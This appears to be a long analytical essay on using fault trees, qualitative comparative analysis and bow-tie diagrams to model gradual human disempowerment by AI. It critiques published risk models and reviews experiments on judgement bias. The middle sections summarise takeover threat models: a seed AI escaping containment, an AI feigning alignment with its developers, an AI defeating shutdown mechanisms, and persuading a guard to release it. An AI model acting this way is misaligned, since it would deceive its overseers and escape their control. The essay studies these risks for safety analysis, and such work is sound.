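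The World Bank's *A Guide to Assessing Needs* recommends fault trees to organisations that want to know why they are underperforming. The top event in its example is a matter of degree, "40 percent of city street lights are not functioning". The tree does contain an AND gate, under which the city has too few field technicians only if training has been delayed and late budget approvals have held up hiring. The gate is a strange choice, because a city that couldn't hire would presumably be short of technicians however promptly it trained them, and delayed training could plausibly cause a shortage on its own too. With an OR gate there, a manager who fixed one of the two problems would no longer expect the shortage to disappear. Neither version is based on failure data, so the choice of gate depends on who takes part in the analysis.

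The guide warns that the method relies heavily on subjective opinion and that one wrongly identified cause can spoil the results that follow from it. It advises consulting as many experts as possible and validating the tree externally. It also says that the technique works best on problems of medium complexity, and that a tree for a very complex problem can be difficult to manage or overwhelming to interpret. A society-wide loss of influence is far more complex than the problems the technique suits best.

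Child protection is one of the harder cases. The University of Chicago Magazine describes how Tina Rzepnicki, a social work researcher, came across root-cause analysis in an article on failed military operations and applied it to child-protection cases in Illinois. She used it because it examines each decision separately instead of lumping them together. An opinion article in the Chronicle of Social Change, however, argues that there is no clear evidence that breaking a child's death down into component failures has prevented later deaths, partly because the investigations stop at human error and leave out the conditions in which people were working. Deaths from maltreatment are rare enough that a real improvement might not show up in one agency's figures, so this is weak evidence of failure, and evidence of success is equally hard to find.

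### Getting the gates from real cases

All of these trees begin with what experts believe about causes. In *qualitative comparative analysis*, which the American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, the researcher instead collects cases whose outcomes are already known and derives the AND and OR combinations from them. A typical study has between 10 and 50 cases, according to *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, a guide from TASO, a British organisation that evaluates university programmes.

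The researcher first codes each case as a row of ones and zeros, recording whether each condition was present and whether the outcome occurred. A *truth table* then groups the cases that have the same combination of conditions. With three conditions, eight combinations are possible, and each additional condition doubles that number.

*Boolean minimisation* simplifies the table. If two combinations have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference and the researcher strikes it out. Writing a capital letter for a condition that is present and a small letter for one that is absent:

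A·B·C + A·B·c = A·B

The researcher, or more often a program, repeats this until nothing more can be removed. The remaining combinations are called *prime implicants*. In an ordinary fault tree, where an event can only make the top event more likely, they are the minimal cut sets. In Ragin's method, a prime implicant can also include the absence of a condition.

### Eighteen democracies between the wars

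The standard teaching example is about why some European democracies survived the years between the world wars and others broke down. It uses data from the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset, which Benoît Rihoux and Gisèle De Meur adapted for a 2009 textbook. R Documentation's *Lipset's indicators for the survival of democracy during the inter-war period* gives the cut-offs. A country counts as wealthy (W) if it produced at least 550 dollars per person, urban (U) if at least half its people lived in towns of 20,000 or more, literate (L) if at least 75 per cent could read, and industrial (I) if at least 30 per cent of the workforce was in industry. It counts as stable (S) if it had fewer than ten cabinets in the period.

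The first version of the table left out stability and set a higher bar for wealth. As TASO shows, three of its six rows were contradictory, and those three rows held 11 of the 18 countries. Germany looked exactly like Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain. Austria looked like France and Sweden, and Finland, whose democracy survived, looked like Hungary, Poland and Estonia, whose democracies did not. Lowering the bar for wealth separates Finland from its three neighbours in the table. Adding stability separates Germany and Austria from the survivors:

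| Countries | W | U | L | I | S | Democracy survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Britain, Czechoslovakia, Netherlands | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| France, Sweden | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Finland, Ireland | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Germany | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Austria | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Estonia | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Hungary, Poland | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
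| Italy, Romania | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Greece, Portugal, Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The first two rows differ only in U, and the second and third only in I. Minimising them gives

Survival = W·L·S·I + W·L·S·u

Wealth, literacy and stability are in both terms, so each was a necessary condition of survival among these countries. Minimising the other six rows gives

Breakdown = w·u·i + W·L·I·s

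The first term covers the eight poor countries, and the second covers Germany and Austria. The second term is rather odd as a cut set, because it seems to list wealth, literacy and industry among the causes of breakdown. They appear only because the two rich countries that failed happened to have them, and the data include no, say, rich, illiterate and unstable country to show that they were irrelevant.

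This is the main weakness of the method. Five conditions have 32 possible combinations and only nine of them occurred. The other 23 are *logical remainders*, and the researcher has to decide what to do about them. Schneider and Wagemann (2006) discuss this as the problem of limited diversity. If the software may assume whatever makes the answer shortest, the formulas shrink to

Survival = W·S

Breakdown = w + s

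Under the shorter formula, poverty alone is enough to bring down a democracy, whereas the longer one also requires few towns and little industry. Both formulas fit all 18 countries. Every poor country in the sample was also rural and unindustrialised, so these cases cannot show whether one of those conditions would have been enough or all three were needed.

It is more defensible to assume that each of the five conditions can only help a democracy. Germany and Austria fell despite their wealth, literacy and industry, so an unstable country without those advantages would have fallen too, and instability (s) is a cut set on its own. Finland and Ireland survived with only wealth, literacy and stability, so any country with all three should survive. That decides 22 of the 32 combinations. The cases do not settle the other ten, which are all stable countries that lack wealth or literacy but have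 some other advantage. The true tree could be anything from s + w·u·i to s + w + l. jmsallan, in *Intermediate solutions in QCA analysis using R*, explains how researchers use similar counterfactual reasoning to decide which remainders to admit.

So even with 18 real cases, the choice between AND and OR rests partly on assumptions about countries that never existed. But those assumptions are visible and concern ten specific combinations that historians could debate.

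### How much the formula explains

The perfect fit is less impressive than it looks, because Rihoux and De Meur's final version adds a condition that resolves exactly the contradictions that remained in the first. TASO describes adding conditions and moving cut-offs as a normal part of the method, which makes sense if the aim is to refine a theory. But adding enough conditions eventually gives every country its own row, which makes contradictions impossible. Frequent changes of cabinet may also be an early symptom of a failing democracy, in which case S partly restates the outcome.

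Czechoslovakia counts as a survivor, although Germany dismantled it in 1938 and 1939. That is defensible if the question is whether democracies broke down from within. But the boundary problem arises again here, because whether a country counts as a survivor depends on whether its neighbours are part of the system.

The Great Depression hit all of these countries, though not equally. If a researcher added "the country suffered an economic depression" as a condition, it would be present in every row, so it couldn't explain why some cases ended differently from others. Minimisation can find a common cause only if it affected some countries and spared others. This matters for disempowerment because cheap, capable AI could easily affect every country.

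Schneider and Rohlfing (2014) treat patterns across cases as insufficient for causal inference, so they combine them with close study of individual cases. Berg-Schlosser and De Meur (1994) returned to the inter-war period in *Conditions of Democracy in Interwar Europe*, using Boolean methods to test the main hypotheses about democratic breakdown in sixteen states, with a much wider range of conditions. In *Sailing the Ship through the Storm*, Kailitz compared the period's democracies worldwide and used *process tracing* in twelve of them, following the evidence for each causal step within a single case. This method could show whether unstable cabinets in Germany helped to end its democracy or merely accompanied its decline.

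### Outcomes that come in degrees

Ragin later extended the method to *fuzzy sets*, in which a case can partly belong to a category. Schneider and Wagemann explain that researchers use theory and evidence to score membership between 0 and 1. In the fuzzy version of the inter-war data, Austria scores 0.81 for wealth, 0.43 for stability and 0.05 for the survival of its democracy. Belgium scores 0.95 for survival. A case's score for an AND combination is the lowest of its scores for the conditions combined, and its score for an OR combination is the highest, so Austria scores 0.43 for "wealthy and stable".

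This directly answers the complaint that influence isn't simply present or absent. It suits the problem better than the multi-value version of the method, which allows several categories for each condition but, as Vink and van Vliet (2007) point out, still needs an outcome that either occurs or doesn't. The choice of gate matters as much as before, though. If people have lost influence to degree 0.6 in the economy, 0.3 in the state and 0.8 in culture, an AND gate gives an overall loss of 0.3 and an OR gate gives 0.8.

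Degrees of membership can also make a clear result ambiguous. Researchers test whether a combination leads to survival by calculating its *consistency*, the extent to which cases in the combination are also survivors. The combination that describes France and Sweden has a consistency of 0.71, below the often-used cut-off of 0.8, although both democracies survived. One reason is Austria, which just misses the halfway mark for stability and so counts as a partial member that failed. The combination's consistency for breakdown is 0.50, so it supports neither outcome.

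Researchers can also include the order of events. *QCA extensions* cites Ragin's suggestion of adding a true-or-false condition such as "class mobilization preceded ethnic mobilization". This serves the same purpose as a priority-AND gate and needs no new algebra, but it doubles the number of rows in the table again.

### No cases to compare

TASO requires cases in which the outcome occurred and cases in which it didn't, and each condition has to be present in some cases and absent in others. Neither requirement can be met for disempowerment. The worked tree for disempowerment has seven basic events, so its truth table would have 128 rows. Every society in history would fall in the rows where human labour is still necessary, and none would have the outcome. Minimising such a table could show only that permanent disempowerment by AI has never happened. If it happened everywhere at once, there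 would be only one case, and perhaps nobody able to analyse it.

Parts of the tree, such as the state branch, are more promising. In that branch, people lose influence only if the government stops needing them and formal political checks also fail. Researchers could compare states that came to depend less on their citizens, through oil, foreign aid or professional armies, and see whether citizens kept more influence where courts and legislatures were strong. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which fits the AND gate. But Norway also taxes its citizens heavily and employs many of them, so the first condition is only partly met and would get a fuzzy score well below 1.

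## What have existing trees for AI catastrophe shown?

Existing trees for AI catastrophe take their branches from published arguments and their probabilities, if they have any, from expert opinion, because they can't be derived from past cases. Most cover an AI system that escapes human control or that somebody misuses. These models either exclude gradual disempowerment or include it as a consequence or a single chain of events. They are still the models most similar to the worked tree, and they have much the same problems with gates and shared causes.

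### One takeover, six conditions

Barrett and Baum (2017) drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Its top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the scenario it models, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version produces a more intelligent one, until one has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

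Catastrophe occurs in the model only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence is achievable from a seed AI, somebody builds that AI, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them. People can't change whether superintelligence is possible, and they can't count on the AI to make its own goals safe or on being able to deter it. The model's five interventions all act on the other three conditions.

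Review boards could block risky projects or insist on containment, and funders could encourage safety research. Human enhancement, such as brain-computer interfaces, might let people keep up with an AI that improved slowly, but not with one that improved very fast. Confinement restricts an AI from within, for instance by allowing it only to answer questions, and enforcement uses one AI to restrain another.

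Barrett and Baum show these interventions as arrows pointing at basic events, a convention from *influence diagrams*, which represent how decisions change the chances of events. Each basic event gets its own arrow because an intervention may work better on some than on others. For example, a review board could presumably stop a large laboratory project more easily than it could stop an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. The arrows also show that review boards affect both whether anyone builds the seed AI and whether it has any containment, so an ineffective board would be a common cause of weakness in both defences.

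The model has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without a lot more research. They were also unsure whether some gates should be AND or OR, so they labeled two of them "AND/OR?" and suggested working through every combination. One of these gates covers four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI rewrites itself, openness to correction, and anything else that might help. It is an AND gate if any one measure would be enough, because all four must then fail, and an OR gate if the AI needs all four, because a single failure is then enough. The other gate is one level up and combines these built-in measures with those that people take while the AI is improving itself.

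With an invented probability of 0.5 for each of the four built-in failures and for the failure of the later measures, the chance that the AI ends up with unsafe goals is:

| | Built-in or later measures would be enough (AND) | Both are needed (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one built-in measure would be enough (AND) | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| All four built-in measures are needed (OR) | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Barrett and Baum mention that an analyst could assign a probability to each combination. Publishing the table is better, because equal weights, for example, would give an average of exactly 50 per cent and hide from a policymaker that the answer might be 3 per cent or 97 per cent.

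They did not flag every doubtful gate. They first write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then restate the condition with *and*. On the first reading, containment has failed once the AI becomes superintelligent, even if it never escapes. The second reading fits their definition better, because containment is supposed to stop the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, and either barrier could do that. If each barrier independently fails half the time, the probability that containment fails is 0.75 on the first reading and 0.25 on the second.

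Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, then used the model to represent a dispute between two writers on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. The two disagreed partly about whether an AI could develop desirable values by itself. The estimated risk depended heavily on whose judgement the analyst used, and the best strength of confinement depended on the balance between two of the disputed quantities. Locating a disagreement is a good use of a tree, but the tree couldn't settle which writer was right.

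For gradual disempowerment, the important choice in ASI-PATH is how to define the top event. Barrett and Baum assume that a superintelligence able to dominate the world is not a catastrophe in itself, so humanity could "lose control of its own destiny" without triggering the top event. They call this position contestable and don't advocate it, but adopt it because much of the discussion of superintelligence effectively does the same. Under this assumption, the end-state Kulveit and colleagues fear, a permanent loss of influence, would count as a catastrophe only if the AI then did something terrible. The model also requires a decisive advantage, whereas gradual disempowerment could come about through thousands of ordinary systems that each lack one.

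A later decision tree, in *TASRA* (2023), puts diffuse harm first. *TASRA* is a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, and its tree follows what the paper describes as the basic principle of a fault tree, which is to cover every possible failure by asking a series of questions. The first question is whether anyone can identify a unified group, such as a company or an army, as primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the harm belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", where gradual disempowerment would fit easily.

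The tree is exhaustive because every harm either has such a group behind it or doesn't. *TASRA* acknowledges that this is a weak guarantee, since sorting analyses by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive but uninformative. The catch-all boxes in ASI-PATH, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", similarly make its tree formally complete without identifying causes an engineer could inspect.

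### Where a figure of 12.8 per cent comes from

A study that appeared in June 2026 went much further with numbers. It used a *bow-tie*, a diagram with a fault tree of causes on the left of a central event and a tree of consequences on the right. The central event is the loss of human control over advanced AI with "autonomous strategic agency". Six threats lead to it, each with two or three safeguards in the way. The analysts took a probability for each threat, and for the failure of each safeguard, from published surveys, books, reports and online discussions:

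| Threat | Chance by 2070 | Safeguards, with the chance that each fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself explosively | 0.15 | Containment 0.60; computing controls 0.40; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.016 |
| AI seeks power and resources | 0.18 | Testing and audits 0.50; international governance 0.55; computing controls 0.40 | 0.020 |
| AI only pretends to share its developers' aims | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.60; monitoring 0.50; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.027 |
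| AI's values become fixed | 0.12 | Procedures for updating values 0.55; monitoring 0.50; alignment techniques 0.45 | 0.015 |
| AI defeats shutdown mechanisms | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; spare kill switches 0.60; computing controls 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Someone turns AI into a weapon | 0.10 | Access control 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 0.025 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the others in its row. In the first row, 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.016. In fault tree terms, an AND gate joins each threat to the failure of its safeguards, and an OR gate joins the six rows. The study treats the threats as mutually exclusive and adds the six products, which gives a total of about 12.4 per cent.

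The analysts then gave each input a range instead of a single value and ran 1,000 simulations, drawing a new value for every input each time. The median was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the runs fell between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent. That spread is remarkably narrow, given that the expert opinions the study cites include a range of 10 to 80 per cent for losing control of a superintelligent system.

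The simulation produces such a narrow interval because it draws all 23 inputs independently. In any one run, some threats come out more likely than expected and others less likely, some safeguards stronger and others weaker, and most of these differences cancel. Running 100,000 simulations wouldn't widen it, because extra runs only estimate the same interval more precisely.

Some of the inputs are the same safeguard under different labels. Alignment techniques and computing controls each appear in three rows, and monitoring and international governance each appear in two, so these four safeguards fill ten of the 17 places. A single run might give alignment techniques a failure rate of 37 per cent against one threat and 53 per cent against another. Drawing one value per run for each repeated safeguard would be more sensible, although with the published ranges it would widen the interval by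 only about a fifth.

Uncertainty about how hard alignment is could affect nearly every row. If it is much harder than researchers hope, deception is more likely, training and monitoring are less reliable, and shutdown mechanisms are easier to defeat. In the extreme case where all 23 inputs rise and fall together within their published ranges, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. In the study's own sensitivity test, moving just the six threat probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top raises the result from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent. Both results lie well outside the interval that the study presents as evidence of robustness.

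Multiplying the failure probabilities within a row is a separate problem, because it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The analysts say that correlated failures could make their estimate too low, but they don't calculate by how much. Three safeguards cannot all fail more often than the most reliable of them does, so the probability for the first row could be as high as 0.40, instead of 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.108. If the safeguards in every row failed together as often as they could, the total would be about 38 per cent, three times the published figure. The true total is presumably between the two, but nobody has the data to say where. The beta-factor model would be one way to represent the correlation.

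The inputs are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The 0.60 for containment rests partly on role-playing games in which a person playing an AI persuaded a person playing its guard to let it out. According to the notes, the analysts inferred many of the other ranges, which no source gives directly. They inferred the 0.18 for power-seeking partly from a survey in which AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, so it is partly circular for them to later cite their result's agreement with expert surveys as support.

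The study also gives the expected severity of losing control as 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and concludes that measures taken afterwards would be effective in most scenarios. But 1.85 is low mainly because the published formula multiplies each consequence by the model's 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Dividing by that probability gives about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up the scores for six consequences. The 1.85 figure therefore offers little reassurance about what would happen if control were lost.

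### On the far side of the knot

The fifth of the bow-tie's six consequences is "Human marginalization / disempowerment / extinction". Emergency shutdown, emergency isolation and international enforcement could each stop the central event from leading to it, and their failure probabilities are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50. Multiplying these by the central event's probability of 0.128 gives about 2.9 per cent. That figure combines extinction with marginalisation, and counts marginalisation only where this follows a loss of control over a powerful AI.

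In Kulveit and colleagues' account, by contrast, people could lose their influence without anyone losing control of an AI system. This gradual route would never pass through the centre of the bow-tie, so it contributes nothing to the 12.8 per cent or the 2.9 per cent. An emergency shutdown would also be a poor remedy if the systems were running the payroll and the tax office exactly as instructed.

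*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a smaller bow-tie in a review of older safety techniques and how they might apply to AI. The central event is that a human "loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". The causes on the left include deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a rapid cycle of self-improvement. The consequences on the right include the AI pursuing its own goals. The diagram is only meant as an illustration, but it shows how hard it is to separate causes from consequences, since an AI that deceives its developers is presumably already pursuing its own goals.

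Both bow-ties also list some form of human oversight among the measures that limit the damage after people have lost control. In the June 2026 study these are "human-in-the-loop decision overrides", which fail 55 per cent of the time. But if people can still override the system, it isn't clear in what sense they have lost control of it. An analyst could avoid this problem by defining the central event as a partial or temporary loss of control, but that definition would need the kind of threshold that makes gradual disempowerment difficult to define. A bow-tie depends on a sharp central event even more than a fault tree does, because everything else in it has to fall clearly before or after that event.

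To adapt the diagram, an analyst would put disempowerment at the top of a tree and join two routes beneath it with an OR gate. One route would be the takeover, with its six threats, and the other would be the gradual loss of influence in the economy, the state and culture. After removing extinction, the 2.9 per cent would cover only the takeover branch, so the total could be higher.

The fault tree that Touzet and colleagues offer as an example concerns a different top event, a disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. They say the branches could include convincing fake media (A) AND a failure of human oversight to detect it (B) OR the targeting of persuadable voters (C) OR amplification by a platform's recommendation system (D). Read by the usual rules, in which AND comes before OR, this is:

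T = A·B + C + D

The minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {C} and {D}, so targeting voters would destabilise an election even if nobody had made any fakes. The intended equation was probably closer to A·B·(C + D), in which fakes and failed detection are both necessary and the material reaches voters in one of two ways. We shouldn't read too much into a sentence in a table, but writing out the equation is useful here because most readers would accept the sentence yet reject the implication that targeting voters is enough on its own.

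Their main recommendation is to build scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and to estimate the probability of each step, two activities that AI researchers usually keep apart. They complain that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between steps. The June 2026 study builds such scenarios but does not estimate the probability of each step.

### Gradual loss as a chain

Of these models, only *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives gradual loss of control its own diagram. The paper, whose chain from labour displacement to unaffordable necessities appeared earlier alongside the worked tree, classifies six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions and then draws a flowchart for each. It classifies sudden loss of control as linear and caused by a single agent, and gradual loss as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many interacting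 agents.

That classification seems right, but the flowchart doesn't reflect it. The study lists traditional techniques as suitable for linear risks and methods that examine interactions as suitable for non-linear ones, yet the flowchart shows the gradual case as a one-way sequence. It has no feedback loops, such as companies that grew rich from automation lobbying for more of it.

The flowchart also requires an event, which here is the displacement of human labour. By contrast, according to the study, no single event triggers environmental damage from data centres because the process is continuous. The displacement of labour would also be continuous, so the same point applies to it.

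Its historical analogy is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost almost a trillion dollars in value and rebounded within half an hour. Automated trading had spread for years before a large sell order and the algorithms' reactions to it set off the crash. This is a reasonable precedent for Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but a poor one for gradual disempowerment, which might involve no crash.

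### Tracing in both directions

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adopts the nuclear industry's combination of event trees and fault trees. Assessors trace paths in both directions between the characteristics of an AI system (its capabilities, knowledge, tools and access) and the areas of life in which harm occurs, such as people's privacy or a society's institutions.

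In one of the backward examples, mass manipulation of society would require advanced modelling of human psychology, which would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. A path found in only one direction suggests that the search in the other was incomplete. Searching in both directions therefore partly remedies the problem of the forgotten valve, although both searches depend on the same people's imagination.

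Two features suit gradual harm better than anything in the bow-ties. Assessors have to consider harms from competence as well as from failure, which matters here because an AI that did a clerk's job perfectly would make clerks unnecessary. They can also label the links in a path with *propagation operators*, which name the ways a harm spreads or grows. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose medical diagnoses are slightly biased against one group. Small harms add up over many patients (accrual), other hospitals adopt similar models (correlation), and doctors adjust their practice until they rely on the system (entrainment). The result is a public health problem that no one could detect from a single diagnosis.

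With citizens in place of patients and benefit decisions in place of diagnoses, this is a fair description of how a welfare office might lose the ability to work without AI. But an operator identifies only the mechanism, not its strength. Calling a link "entrainment" doesn't show whether officials would forget how to decide a case in two years or twenty. For links that run through society, Wisakanto and colleagues expect most assessors to rely on structured expert judgement.

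The assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity instead of exact probabilities. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. Bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 12.8 per cent, but if a path has four steps and each band covers a factor of ten, the estimated likelihood of the whole path can still vary by a factor of 10,000. The severity scales also cover harms such as deaths, economic damage and environmental damage, but don't measure influence.

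The larger obstacle is that the assessment covers one AI system at a time. A payroll program, a legal assistant and a news recommender might each be rated low risk even though together they displace much of the human work on which people's influence depends. An assessor can mention this combined effect under correlation, which covers whether other systems behave similarly, but no developer is responsible for it.

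Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that classic fault trees are enough for AI, because an AI system can find ways to fail that nobody had mapped. They compare such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Legislatures and companies also rewrite their own rules, so the comparison fits the institutions in a disempowerment tree at least as well as it fits the software.

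### Rankings without probabilities

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's unsolved problems. They found no agreement on whether to use fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or something else for a given type of risk. They focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "subsets" of loss of control. They explicitly exclude labour displacement, though they think some of the methodological questions may carry over. The most recent agenda for AI risk models therefore leaves out E1, the most important event in the worked tree.

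The methodological questions do carry over. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independent inputs and that this assumption is "rarely justified", because an AI that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. Accounting for these correlations can require an estimate for every pair of inputs. Five inputs have ten pairs, ten have 45, and the 23 on the left of the June 2026 bow-tie have 253. An analyst who had to guess most of those correlations might end up more uncertain than before.

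Such models are also impossible to check against outcomes, because they exist to prevent those outcomes. A model that covers only some possible scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can be good enough for comparing safeguards, but it is dangerous to treat it as proof that a system is safe enough to release. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) makes the related argument that expert estimates of catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them, and that policymakers can ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than a probability.

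Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than accuracy. If two models give very different estimates of expected damage but both rank intervention A above B and B above C, a government can act on that ranking. This is a less demanding standard, which trees for AI catastrophe might meet.

The June 2026 study shows how a ranking can also go wrong. It moved groups of safeguards to the ends of their ranges and found that alignment techniques mattered most, changing the result by 10.5 per cent of its value in either direction. International governance and shutdown mechanisms came next at 5 to 6 per cent, and access control came last at about 4 per cent. But the test left out computing controls, which also appear in three rows. The same calculation on the published inputs gives them about 11.5 per cent, which would put them first. Because every safeguard's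 range is equally wide, the ranking mostly reflects how many rows the analysts put each safeguard in and how much those rows contribute to the result.

The order can also depend on a gate, as it does in the worked tree. Agreement between several models would be weak evidence if they all used the same gate because they relied on the same few books. A more demanding test would change the doubtful gates, as Barrett and Baum proposed, and keep only the recommendations that still hold.

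The structure of the June 2026 bow-tie is useful even without its probabilities. It shows that four safeguards fill ten of the 17 places, so anyone relying on the model should first ask what could defeat those four. The 12.8 per cent figure alone does not reveal that these safeguards recur, that they might fail together, or that the model had no branch for people who lose their influence while every AI system does what it was told.

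## What do experiments show about trees and pre-mortems as aids to thought?

People who draw a fault tree for disempowerment have no failure records, so they must judge which branches to include and how likely each one is. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement since the 1970s, mostly with fault trees for a car that won't start. Experiments on the pre-mortem are fewer and harder to interpret.

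### The branch nobody missed

In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The six named branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. A seventh, "all other problems", covered the rest. Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

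People who saw the full tree put an average of 7.8 cases under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting, ignition and mischief branches combined. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 46.8 cases under "all other problems". They put 14.0. A third group, whose tree lacked the other three named branches, should have put 61.1 cases under "all other problems" but put 22.7.

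Even the rise from 7.8 to 14.0 is mostly due to the shares having to add up to 100. For every 100 cases they assigned to the battery, fuel and engine branches, people with the full tree assigned about 15 to "all other problems", and people with the pruned tree assigned about 16. The pruned-tree group made almost no allowance for the missing branches, which included starter and ignition failures. If they had fully allowed for them, they would have assigned about 88.

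Experienced mechanics did better but still made a large error. When three branches were missing, their figure for "all other problems" rose by about half as much as it should have, even though they presumably knew about omitted causes such as the ignition.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that changing the amount of detail in the tree made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. People with similar knowledge of cars gave very different answers because they saw different trees, but comparing their answers doesn't show which tree gave the most accurate estimates.

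Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH, a fault tree for AI catastrophe, has boxes for "other seed AI" and "other failure", though anyone who estimated their probabilities would probably set them too low. The June 2026 bow-tie has six threats and no box for others, which amounts to giving every other threat a probability of zero.

### Why "all other problems" stays small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first was *availability*. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few to mind. The second was ambiguity. Someone whose tree has no ignition branch might remember worn spark plugs but reasonably file them under "other engine problems". The third was credibility, since people might assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important.

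Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story that came with the tree. They also observed separately which causes people thought of and how they sorted causes into branches. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories made it worse. Credibility explained none of the error, although participants had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

This casts doubt on the easiest remedy, which is to warn people that the tree may be incomplete. A warning should help people who trust the tree too much, but it does little for people who can't think of what is missing. Ambiguity would also be hard to remove from a tree for disempowerment. For example, an AI system that advises people how to vote could go under either the state or culture.

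Asking people to list more reasons for a failure can backfire. In one of the four experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to produce more reasons gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. The longer list felt harder to write, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. People who knew relatively little about the subject relied on how easy or hard recall felt, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. Pruned trees misled the more knowledgeable people less, though they still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

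Knowledge of the subject therefore helps, but it is unclear who has that knowledge about disempowerment. An economist, a historian of oil states and an AI researcher each know something about a different branch, so a panel of all three would probably leave fewer gaps than any one of them. But while an experienced mechanic has seen hundreds of failures, nobody on the panel has seen a completed case of disempowerment.

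### Probabilities that follow the wording

Split branches seem more important partly because of a general feature of how people judge probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of *support*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s stands for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

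P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* a description means replacing it with a list of its parts. The list reminds people of evidence that the shorter description didn't, so the parts together tend to have more support than the whole.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "recovery fails" has a support of 4 and "recovery succeeds" has a support of 6. The judged probability of failure is then 4/10, or 0.4. An analyst can change this probability without any new evidence by unpacking either outcome. If the analyst unpacks failure into "people do not notice the loss in time" and "people cannot coordinate to reverse it", each with a support of 3, the judged probability of failure rises to 6/12, or 0.5. If the analyst instead unpacks success into strikes, elections and court rulings, each also with a support of 3, it falls to 4/13, or about 0.31.

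A fault tree breaks failure into its causes but leaves success as a single phrase, so drawing one should tend to make the top event seem more likely when the causes sit under OR gates. AND gates can have the opposite effect. If people are reluctant to call any step more than 99 per cent certain, dividing one near-certain condition into 100 independent steps reduces its estimated probability to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The same reluctance to go below 1 per cent gives an OR gate with 100 independent causes a probability of about 63 per cent. An advocate could therefore push the estimate in either direction by adding boxes, perhaps unintentionally.

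Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts exceed their estimate for the whole by more when they estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. Asking "in how many cases out of 100?" should therefore help, although Fischhoff and colleagues asked about cars this way and still got large errors. The question is also rather artificial for disempowerment, since nobody has experience of many civilisations that built advanced AI.

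The excess also grows when the evidence is compatible with several parts. For example, a report that AI has replaced most of a ministry's staff might seem to support the economic, political and cultural branches. People could then raise their estimate for each branch by a reasonable amount and end up with a total that is too high.

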